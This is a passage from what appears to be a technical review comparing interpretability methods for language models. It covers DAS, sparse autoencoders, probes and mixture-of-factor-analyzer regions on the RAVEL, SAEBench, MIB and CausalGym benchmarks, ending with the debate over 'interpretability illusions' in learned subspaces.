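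The benchmark's definition of success may also be too strict for attributes that depend on each other. If a swap changes the country of Paris to Japan, RAVEL still requires "French" as the language and "Europe" as the continent. But if later layers compute the language from the country, a swap that changed only the country would correctly change the language to "Japanese", and RAVEL would count this as leakage. Huang and colleagues say such ripple effects seem unavoidable for the entangled pairs.

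The leakage in both directions does not rule out this explanation. Even if the language follows from the country, a language swap could also change the country, because DAS could learn to change the language by copying the country. Its loss for language does not penalise this. MDAS does penalise it, but can find an alternative only if the activation contains separate information about language.

Cities that share a country or a main language, but not both, would provide a better test. Toronto and Montreal are both in Canada, but most people speak English in Toronto and French in Montreal. Toronto and Sydney have the same main language but are in different countries. If swapping a subspace could change Montreal's language to Toronto's, but swapping it between Toronto and Sydney changed neither language nor country, the model would have to store some information about language separately from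 country. If no subspace at any site could do this, even when trained on enough such pairs, there would be much stronger evidence that the network itself ties the two attributes together.

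## Sparse autoencoder features and other featurizers on the same tests

DAS learns new directions for each attribute and needs counterfactual answers to learn them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one large set of features for a whole layer from ordinary text, before anyone has chosen an attribute. Swap tests can still compare the two because both are featurizers, which map an activation to features that a researcher can swap between inputs and map back to an activation.

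### How to swap SAE features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form,

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f holds the feature values, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which favours accurate reconstructions with few active features. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, an SAE often has tens of thousands of features, with perhaps a hundred active at any one token.

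A continent swap with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source takes four steps:

1. Encode both activations to get f_base and f_source.
2. Choose the features that should carry the continent.
3. Replace the values of those features in f_base with their values in f_source.
4. Decode the result, put it in place of h_base and run the remaining layers.

Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a linear probe when they introduced RAVEL. Later benchmarks instead train a mask on swaps, as in Section 4, with one number per feature. The features still come from unlabelled text, but selecting them this way relies on the same kind of counterfactual answers that DAS uses.

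Because reconstruction is imperfect, step 4 also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture about Paris. A researcher can add the error h_base − ĥ_base back after decoding, which gives

h_new = h_base + W_dec(s ∘ (f_source − f_base))

where s is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for the others. With the error restored, a swap that exchanges no features leaves the activation unchanged. Without it, even an empty swap alters the activation. *SAEBench* restores the error in some of its other tests but leaves it out for RAVEL, where restoring it lowered the Cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. A likely reason is that the error still contains information about the base city, which works against the swap.

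This formula has one advantage over a subspace swap: an SAE reads a feature with a row of the encoder and writes it with a column of the decoder, and these can differ. In Section 2's example, with the continent axis at (1, 0) and the alphabet axis at (0.6, 0.8), any swap that reads and writes along the same vector would make errors. Leaving the ReLU aside, an SAE feature that reads with (1, −0.75) and writes along (1, 0) transfers a difference in continent exactly and is unaffected by a difference in alphabet.

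### Why features learned without labels may miss an attribute

SAE training produces a feature for "Asia" only if that feature helps reconstruct activations sparsely. *SAEBench* describes a problem called feature absorption, in which sparsity can work against learning such a feature when one concept implies another. If an SAE has separate features for "India" and "Asia", both are active for Mumbai. Training can make one fewer feature active by adding the Asia direction to the "India" feature and keeping "Asia" inactive for Indian cities.

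Absorption causes continent swaps to transfer country information too. When Mumbai is the source, for example, the "Asia" feature has nothing to transfer, so the swap has to use the "India" feature, which encodes both continent and country.

An SAE may also never learn a rare concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built each artificial activation by adding an average of 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has a feature for, say, Kazakhstan.

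### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAE features could separate a city's country from its continent. They used the 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 small knew both answers after seeing five worked examples. For each featurizer, they trained one mask to change the country and keep the continent, and another to do the reverse. Individual neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference. The results at layer 1 were:

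| Featurizer | Country swap: country correct | Country swap: continent correct | Continent swap: continent correct | Continent swap: country correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 48% | 97% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 49% | 97% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 37% | 52% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84% | 24% | 24% | 81% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 86% | 33% | 32% | 82% |

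Only the OpenAI SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, matched the neurons. But the neurons don't seem to have separated country from continent. Two trivial swaps, copying the whole activation for country and nothing for continent, would produce almost exactly the neurons' scores if slightly less than half of the city pairs share a continent. The masks were close to these swaps, copying 89% of the neurons for country and 12% for continent.

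The other three SAEs did worse than a trivial swap, partly because their reconstructions damaged the model's knowledge. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction and exchanged no features, GPT-2 correctly answered only 56% of one set of prompts and 47% of the other. With the OpenAI SAE, it correctly answered 95% of each set.

The DAS result shows that a subspace can separate country from continent for these 40 cities. It is less clear whether it would work for other cities, because the researchers split the swaps into training and test sets that contain the same cities. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, which leaves ample room to fit 40 particular ones.

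### SAEBench and MIB

*SAEBench* repeated the test on a much larger scale, with more than 200 SAEs of seven types trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Its RAVEL test covered three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). *SAEBench* trained a mask for each attribute on 7,000 swaps, half of which should change the answer and half of which should not. As an upper reference, it also trained MDAS together with a mask, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. A standard modern SAE trained by Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.72–0.74 on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

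The best SAEs on RAVEL were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality. Scores also tended to rise with the number of active features per token, even above 400. Researchers usually prefer 20 to 200 because those features are easier to interpret. Matryoshka training and more active features both reduce absorption, so these results are consistent with absorption causing leakage, but they don't prove it because each change also affects the SAE in other ways.

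These scores are much higher than the 48.6 out of 100 that Huang and colleagues reported for an SAE in the original RAVEL study. The model, the attributes and the way of choosing features all changed, so the gain does not measure how much SAEs have improved.

MIB compares more kinds of featurizer under one procedure. Mueller and colleagues trained masks over individual neurons, principal components and public SAE features, and compared them with DAS and whole-state patching. The table gives each method's IIA on RAVEL at its best layer. It also includes, as a lower reference, the random subspaces that Muratore and Mathis tested.

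| Featurizer | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62% | 51% | 55% | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Whole activation | 62% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Principal components | 70% | 53% | 56% | 74% | 54% | 57% |
| SAE features | 72% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Neurons | 71% | 65% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
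| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 64% | 70% |

SAE features scored about 10 points above a random subspace for continent, 5 or 6 for country, and at most 4 for language. They did slightly better than neurons on two of Gemma's attributes and worse in the other four cases. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer no better units of analysis than neurons for these variables. They also say DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method compared that learns its features from the counterfactual answers. The other methods use those answers only to choose among existing features.

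SAEs did particularly badly on the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On simple questions about colours, SAE features reached 65% in both Gemma and Llama, while whole-state patching reached 77% and 68%, and DAS reached 93% and 91%. SAEs also scored below whole-state patching on the same variable in science questions. A mask that selects every SAE feature would be equivalent to whole-state patching apart from the reconstruction error, so either the reconstruction lost the position or training failed to find a good mask.

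*PLOT* (2026) found a similar ranking on the colour questions in Gemma, averaged over five runs. Masks on SAE features reached 75.6% and masks on principal components 85.7%, while DAS was the most accurate. The paper's own method starts with a quick search for promising sites. Training DAS only at those sites reached 87.5% in about a twentieth of the time that a full DAS search took.

### Non-linear and local featurizers

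DAS was the best method in MIB's original comparison, but it was not the limit of what a swap could achieve. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. One team entered the track for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small network after mixing the base and source values:

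x̂ = tanh(W₂ GeLU(W₁x))

where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler extension uses only tanh. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler version raised IIA from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language. The version with the small network did almost exactly as well. Neither result is available for Gemma, and the simpler version did not improve on DAS for the carry in addition.

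The gains are largest for country and language, the pair that every supervised method in the original RAVEL study failed to separate. For country, the simpler version achieved 57% of the possible gain over a random subspace, compared with 27% for standard DAS. The earlier failure therefore came partly from the method, and the network did not fully tie the two attributes together.

Flexible non-linear maps can also compute a variable that the network itself does not represent, so Arad and colleagues call for more controls. But they also state that the small network operates only during training. If the final swap uses just the rotation, then DAS could have found the better subspace without the small network, and ordinary training missed it. That would make the concern about flexible maps less serious and the original DAS scores less reliable as an upper limit.

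Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the assumption that a concept has the same direction everywhere. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the space of activations into regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a few directions Wₖ along which activations in that region tend to vary. MFA describes an activation as

h ≈ Σₖ rₖ(μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

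where rₖ is the probability that h belongs to region k, and zₖ gives its position along that region's directions. Fitting the regions requires no labels. For MIB, the researchers then trained a mask over the centres and local directions, just as others do with SAE features.

| Variable | Gemma-2-2B: SAE | MFA | DAS | Llama-3.1-8B: SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
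| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Position of the correct option | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

MFA beat SAE features on all eight tests and neuron masks on five. It led DAS by only 0.5 and 1.5 points for continent in the two models, and was well behind it for the position of the correct option. The comparison is not quite even because Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on MIB's own training data, whereas the public SAEs were trained on general text. Regions fitted to prompts about cities may reflect city attributes better. Shafran and colleagues also scored MFA on the validation data and copied the other scores from MIB's paper, so MFA's small leads over DAS mean little.

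In a further experiment on Gemma, the mask could select only the MFA centres. The scores for the three city attributes barely changed, at 86% for continent, 59% for country and 64% for language, but the score for the position of the correct option fell from 80% to 39%. City swaps therefore work mainly by moving the activation from one region to another, which may be why they work best for a broad attribute such as continent.

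### Comparing chosen features with random ones

A good score for SAE features could come from the features or from the search that selects among them. Two abstracts from the machine learning conference ICML describe a diagnostic that addresses this. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* starts from a subspace found by DAS. It restricts the swap to a small number K of features from an existing SAE, trains the restricted swap to imitate the DAS swap, and measures how much of the DAS effect remains. As a control, it repeats the procedure with K random features.

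For multiple-choice questions, the chosen features did better than random ones at some sites. For some RAVEL cases, random features recovered as much of the DAS effect as the chosen ones, so high recovery there was not evidence that the procedure had found features for the attribute. One reason may be that a swap with almost no effect already scores well on RAVEL. In MIB, a random subspace scores 51–62% on RAVEL and DAS scores 64–85%, so the random subspace reaches 73–81% of the DAS score. If the diagnostic also divides raw scores by the DAS score, recovery on RAVEL will look high whatever the features represent.

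Feature selection can also miss good features. In a synthetic test with correlated distractors, one version of the diagnostic found exactly the right features, while an ordinary learned mask did not. MIB relies on such masks, so some of its SAE scores could understate how useful the features are.

*Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* predicts this kind of recovery across Gemma and Qwen models from two properties of the decoder: how well the directions of its best features line up with the DAS subspace, and how many distinct directions they effectively cover. Together, these properties explained 89% of the variation in recovery at sites left out of the fit, while model size alone predicted recovery worse than always guessing the average.

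Korznikov and colleagues applied a more radical control by leaving part of the SAE untrained. They compared a normally trained SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three restricted versions, each with 73,728 features, and scored them with SAEBench's version of RAVEL:

| SAE | What training could change | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions could move up to 37° from a random start | Up to 0.78 |
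| Frozen decoder | Feature directions stayed random | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights stayed random | 0.63 |

The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing rests on the soft-frozen version, whose features are far from random. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. Turning it by 37 degrees can give it a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, and the SAE has more than 70,000 such features to adjust. With the frozen decoder, whose directions are truly random, the score falls by more than 0.1. If an inactive swap scores about 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves at most about half of the trained SAE's gain.

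Even so, a score near 0.6 with random directions shows how much a trained mask can achieve on its own. The same study ran a probing test, which predicts a concept from the single most relevant SAE feature. At one level of sparsity, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Unlike the swap test, the probing test did not separate trained directions from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

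### Finding concepts nobody chose in advance

All of these tests start from an attribute a researcher has already named. DAS requires one, so it cannot reveal that a model also tracks whether a city is a capital unless someone tests for that. Researchers train an SAE once per layer and can then look through its features for concepts they had not expected. *SAEBench* notes that its tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. A low score for continent and language is therefore little evidence about the others.

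This defence still needs evidence that the other features correspond to something the network uses. The usual evidence is that a language model can describe when a feature is active and then use that description to predict the feature's activity on new text. Korznikov and colleagues found that a soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on this test and a fully trained one scored 0.90, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

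MFA also allows open-ended search, since it finds its regions without labels. Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of its decomposition of an activation to be interpretable in context, compared with 29% for SAEs, weighting each part by its size. However, the judging procedures differed. For MFA, people assessed whether an activation's neighbours within a region shared a concept, while for SAEs, a language model compared existing feature descriptions with the text.

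Subspace methods can work with less supervision than DAS. Muratore and Mathis train a subspace from a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and take the expected answers from the model. On science questions, this subspace followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. Someone still has to write the list, so the method can only find a variable that a person has thought of. A direct test of the case for SAEs would count how often an unexpected feature leads to a new hypothesis that then passes a swap test on fresh inputs. RAVEL, SAEBench and MIB don't measure this.

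## Probes and learned directions on grammatical minimal pairs

CausalGym, the grammatical benchmark by Arora and colleagues, allows a more even comparison than RAVEL because its probes and DAS learn from the same sentences (Section 3). Each method produces one direction, and the benchmark applies the same swap to every direction.

### Tasks and scoring

Each of the 29 tasks in CausalGym consists of pairs of sentence openings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". Arora and colleagues based 28 of the tasks on SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammatical tests. Each SyntaxGym test has fewer than 50 items, too few for training, so they turned the items into templates and combined the parts into new sentences. They tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order.

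For each task, the researchers sampled 200 pairs and used each pair in both directions, for 400 training examples. They built 100 test examples in the same way, using no sentences from the training set. DAS learns from the training examples in 100 steps of four. Each sentence serves as the base once, so the probe and the difference of means also learn from all the sentences.

The score of a swap is its log odds ratio. If b is the base sentence, y_b its correct next word and y_s the correct next word for the source, the score is

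log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) ] + log [ p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b) ]

where p is the model's probability without the swap and p\* its probability after the swap. Suppose that after "The author near the senators", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05. A swap from "The authors near the senators" changes these to 0.04 and 0.16. The odds were 4 to 1 for "is" and are now 4 to 1 for "are", so the score is log(4 × 4) = 2.77. Another swap might change the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.40, for a score of log(4 × 40) = 5.08. IIA would count both swaps as equally successful, because both make "are" more probable than "is". The log odds ratio also rewards the size of the change, and it has no upper limit.

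Arora and colleagues trained each method separately at every layer and at the last token of every region of the template, such as the subject or the verb. To get an overall score, they took the best region's score at each layer and averaged these across layers. They reasoned that information about the feature has to pass through every layer, so a good method should find it somewhere in each one.

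### The published ranking

The table shows results averaged over the 29 tasks for Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters. The selectivity column comes from a control described in the next part.

| Method | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means (difference between two clusters found without labels) | 2.13 | 1.85 |
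| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.23 | 4.29 |

Because the scores are logarithms, the gap between DAS and the probe is very large. On a typical example, the probe's swap multiplies the odds of the source's word by about 39, while the DAS swap multiplies them by about 46,000. Replacing the entire activation multiplies them by only about 69.

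The size of the gap depends on the kind of grammar:

| Group of tasks | Example | DAS | Probe | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (4) | "The guard behind the managers" takes "is", "The guards …" takes "are" | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Licensing (7) | "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" takes "ever", "The consultant …" takes "never" | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Garden paths (6) | "While the students dressed, the comedian" takes "was"; without the comma it takes "for" | 14.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
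| Main or subordinate clause (4) | "While the lawyers lost the plans" takes "they", "The lawyers lost the plans" takes a full stop | 14.2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Long-distance dependencies (8) | "I know that the uncle grabbed" takes "him", "I know what …" takes a full stop | 10.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

DAS is only moderately ahead on agreement, the task type closest to the "author" example. Its largest leads are on tasks where the two versions differ by a comma or a few short words.

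The probe's score depends partly on tuning. The probe is not trained on swaps, but Arora and colleagues used swap results to choose the penalty on its weights. They compared several penalties on the three smallest models, and in the 70-million-parameter model the best one raised the score from 1.72 to 2.70. For most larger models, they tried two strong penalties and reported the better result. A very strong penalty turns the logistic direction towards the difference of means, which helps to explain why these two methods score similarly.

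LDA's direction had the smallest tilt of the fitted directions in Section 2's two-dimensional example, but here it does barely better than a random direction. This is probably because LDA gives most weight to directions along which activations of the same class vary little. Those directions can help with classification, but if the base and source also differ little along them, the swap barely changes the activation.

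### Subtracting a control task

A method that can produce any output the researcher asks for will score well whatever the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already examined a version of this problem for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising the tags.

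*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control's random tags make a rather trivial task that does not resemble language, since the control always gives "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb.

Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to swaps by changing the answers. In a task where "John" takes "he" and "Jane" takes "she", the control answers are "dog" and "give". They retrained DAS from scratch to produce these words. The two sentence classes stay the same, so the probe and the difference of means keep their original directions. Selectivity is the log odds ratio on the real task minus the one on the control, again using the best region at each layer.

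On this measure, DAS falls from 10.74 to 3.34 and the probe leads with 4.24. At the regions where DAS did best on the real task, its control score must have averaged at least 7.4, the difference between its two results. DAS can therefore change the odds between "dog" and "give" by a factor of more than 1,000, although neither word is related to the sentence's grammar. DAS is slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models. The probe leads in models with 160 million parameters or more, and the difference of means also beats DAS from 1.4 billion upwards. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

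The probe's selectivity is higher than its ordinary score, so its control score must have been negative at the chosen regions. In one task, "What the young man did was" takes "make" and "What the young man ate was" takes "for". The probe scores 5.59 on this task but has a selectivity of 11.38. The control words are probably not neutral here, because "give" is a verb and fits after "did was", where the control seems to have required "dog". Leaving out this task and its longer variant lowers the probe's average selectivity to 3.86, still above the 3.33 of DAS.

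Low selectivity also supports only a limited conclusion about DAS. DAS trained separate directions to produce "dog" and "are", so the control shows that DAS could have forced the output on the real task, but not that it did.

### An error in the released code

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz reported that CausalGym's code exchanges the token positions of the base and the source. For example, if each word is one token, "lawyers" is the third token of "While the lawyers lost the plans" and the second token of "The lawyers lost the plans". Because of the exchange, the code reads "the" in the first sentence and "lost" in the second. It then fits probes and mean differences to activations from the wrong words, and also copies the source activation from the wrong word.

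If both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the end of the region, the exchange has no effect. This is always the case for ten tasks, the four that test "any" or "ever" and the six that contrast "that" with a question word. On the other 19, the error affects between 12% and 100% of the training pairs. Splitting the published Pythia-1b scores accordingly gives these averages:

| Method | Ten unaffected tasks: log odds ratio | Selectivity | Nineteen affected tasks: log odds ratio | Selectivity |
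|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.31 | 2.22 | 10.97 | 3.92 |
| Linear probe | 4.28 | 4.03 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| Difference of means | 4.26 | 4.01 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.28 | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.43 |

On the unaffected tasks, the probe, the difference of means and whole-state patching are nearly tied on both measures. DAS has more than twice their effect but only slightly more than half their selectivity. The error therefore did not cause the reversal on selectivity, which is clearer without the affected tasks.

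The affected tasks also test different grammar, so the split alone cannot prove that the error lowered the other scores. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore reran the code on the 19 tasks, both as released and with the positions corrected, in the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. For the three models whose weights had not changed since publication, the released version reproduced the published scores to two decimals, except for some LDA scores. The correction raised the median score for the difference of means from 58–78% of the whole-state score, depending on the model, to 96–98%. The probes reached 96–100%. The first principal component and k-means stayed at 12–36%, so their low scores have another cause.

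After retraining with the correct positions, DAS scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score and beat every other method on all 19 tasks in all five models. In a separate measurement on Pythia-1b, DAS scored a median of 2.24 times the whole-state score over all 29 tasks, close to the published 2.38.

With the correction, DAS still has the largest effect, but the probe's lead over the difference of means nearly disappears. A single direction from either method now affects this output about as much as copying the whole activation does. The probe's gap from DAS therefore no longer suggests that the probe missed some of the grammatical information at a site, as it could in the published table. DAS can exceed the effect of copying the whole activation because its objective rewards any further increase in the probability of the target word.

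DAS also scores close to or below whole-state patching on selectivity. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the published tables to calculate the median ratio of DAS's selectivity to that of whole-state patching for each of the nine model sizes. The median ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 and was above 1 only in the two smallest models.

### Pairs that change more than one thing

The number tasks are less minimal than the "author" example because their templates draw the singular and plural nouns separately. A pair can therefore contrast "senators" with "minister", and a swap for number might also carry over the noun's identity. CausalGym would not detect this, because it scores only the target output and has no counterpart to RAVEL's Iso.

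Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether the second difference could explain why DAS exceeds whole-state patching. They built new pairs from the same sentences in which only the number changed, and swapped the model's last activation before the output. At that point, whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the input sentence. The median effect of DAS across tasks was 1.20 to 2.14 times as large, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs. Changing only the noun, not its number, had no effect on average, so the extra effect does not come from the noun's identity. These tests cannot distinguish the concept of number from features of the plural word form, because the two always change together.

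### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. A typical prompt describes a film as "sweet", adds "I cherished it" and ends with "This movie is". Changing the two emotional words should change the next word from positive to negative. The score is the average effect of an activation swap on the output, as a percentage of the effect of changing the input. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 109.8% at its best layer, and the direction from logistic regression scored 71.1%.

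Tanyel and Ayvaz report that the code trained the DAS direction with swaps at the adjective alone, but that the published score comes from swapping along it at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at every position scores exactly 100%, because all later layers then receive the same input as in the source run.

They reran the code in seven models, with three training runs each. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4% that accounts for choosing the best layer. This agrees with the published score but does not establish that the direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching. The interval also included 100% in five other models, but it was entirely below 100% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the direction scored 79.0%. Pythia-410m, one of the five, is borderline. It scored 198.8%, and its interval of 91.9% to 271.0% includes 100%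 only because of a correction for the small number of prompts.

DAS's lead over logistic regression looks more secure, since the probe's score of 71.1% is below the whole interval for DAS in Pythia-1.4b. But the probe's score is also uncertain and may depend on the penalty, as it did in CausalGym.

### A better direction or a stronger optimiser

DAS may score higher because it finds a better direction, since its training takes the later layers into account and a probe's does not. The sentiment result fits this interpretation. Logistic regression reproduced less than three quarters of the natural effect, so a better direction could still raise the score, and DAS raised it to about the natural level.

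The other interpretation is that DAS is a stronger optimiser with access to the outputs, so it finds a way to raise the score beyond what the network does with the feature. Most of the grammatical results fit this interpretation better. After the correction, the probes score almost as high as whole-state patching, which leaves almost no gap for a better direction to close, and DAS scores above both. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained DAS with a loss that targeted the effect of whole-state patching instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This removed most of the excess, even though the network, the pairs and the form of the swap were the same.

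The smallest Pythia model is an extreme case. On the "No consultant" task, it assigns the correct word the higher probability in only 38% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. Whole-state patching and the probe both score 0.10, changing the odds by about a tenth, while DAS scores 5.50, changing them by a factor of about 245. The model may well represent the difference between "No" and "The", but it barely uses it to choose between "ever" and "never". If the DAS direction does carry that difference, the swap has connected it to the output in a way that the model itself does not. The control task does not reveal this, because DAS still has a higher selectivity here (1.13) than the probe (0.12).

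A large effect can also mislead researchers about where a feature is. For a similar task with "any", Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace the negation through Pythia-1b, from "No" to a later "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. They found that the probe and DAS largely agreed on the most important word at each layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed this path with whole-state patching, but DAS also kept a strong effect at "No" after the information had moved to later words. At layers 6 to 8, swapping along the DAS direction at "No" had 1.1 to 1.4 times the effect of replacing the entire sentence. Replacing the whole activation at "No" had at most 0.06 times that effect, even in combination with another region of the same layer.

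## How a learned swap can exceed what the network itself does

A learned swap can change the output where patching the whole state has almost no effect, as at "No" in Pythia-1b. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen. A learned direction can combine two parts, one that differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays the same.

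### The dormant pathway

A swap along a unit vector v changes the output only if the base and source differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v. Different parts of v can meet these two conditions. Let u be a direction along which the inputs differ but to which no later layer responds. Let t be a perpendicular direction to which later layers do respond, but along which the inputs have the same value. Makelov and colleagues call u causally disconnected and t dormant. Now take

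v = (u + t)/√2

The base and source differ along v because they differ along u. The swap therefore moves the activation along v, and so also along t, by

½ · uᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Later layers respond to this movement along t. Swapping along u alone would have no effect, and swapping along t alone would copy in a value that is already there. The movement is proportional to sin α · cos α, where α is the angle between v and u, so it is largest when v is an equal mixture of u and t.

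A network with three hidden values shows the effect. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third value changes the output to 5, because the network passes its input through that value. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. But this swap leaves the third value at 1 and changes the output through the second value, which is zero on every ordinary input.

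MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values therefore have no effect on the rest of the network.

### Tracking names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a task that other researchers had already analyzed in detail. After "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". According to the earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record at the last token whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

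The researchers trained one DAS direction on the hidden values of this MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The source sentence had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model choose the repeated name, "John". They tested the directions on new names and a new sentence template. They mainly measured the percentage fall in the logit difference, the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average.

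| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
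| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the activation along one direction in a GPT-2 MLP removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, even though swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly increases that preference. Most of the effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. A 100-dimensional subspace behaved similarly, reducing the preference by 62%. Training also found an effective direction when the researchers gave the MLP random weights, so the effect seems to depend more on where the MLP lies in the network than on what it has learned. The researchers expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

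The researchers' success case is the direction in the residual stream. Every part of the residual stream connects to some later layer, so they instead tested the part that three of the name-copying heads cannot receive. Removing that part of the direction changed the result only slightly. The DAS direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The researchers computed the attention-shifting direction from the heads themselves, without training on swaps. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, where earlier information cannot bypass the swap at that token, and supporting the result with evidence other than the change in output.

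### The reply from developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first show that the correct direction in the three-value network also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. That direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

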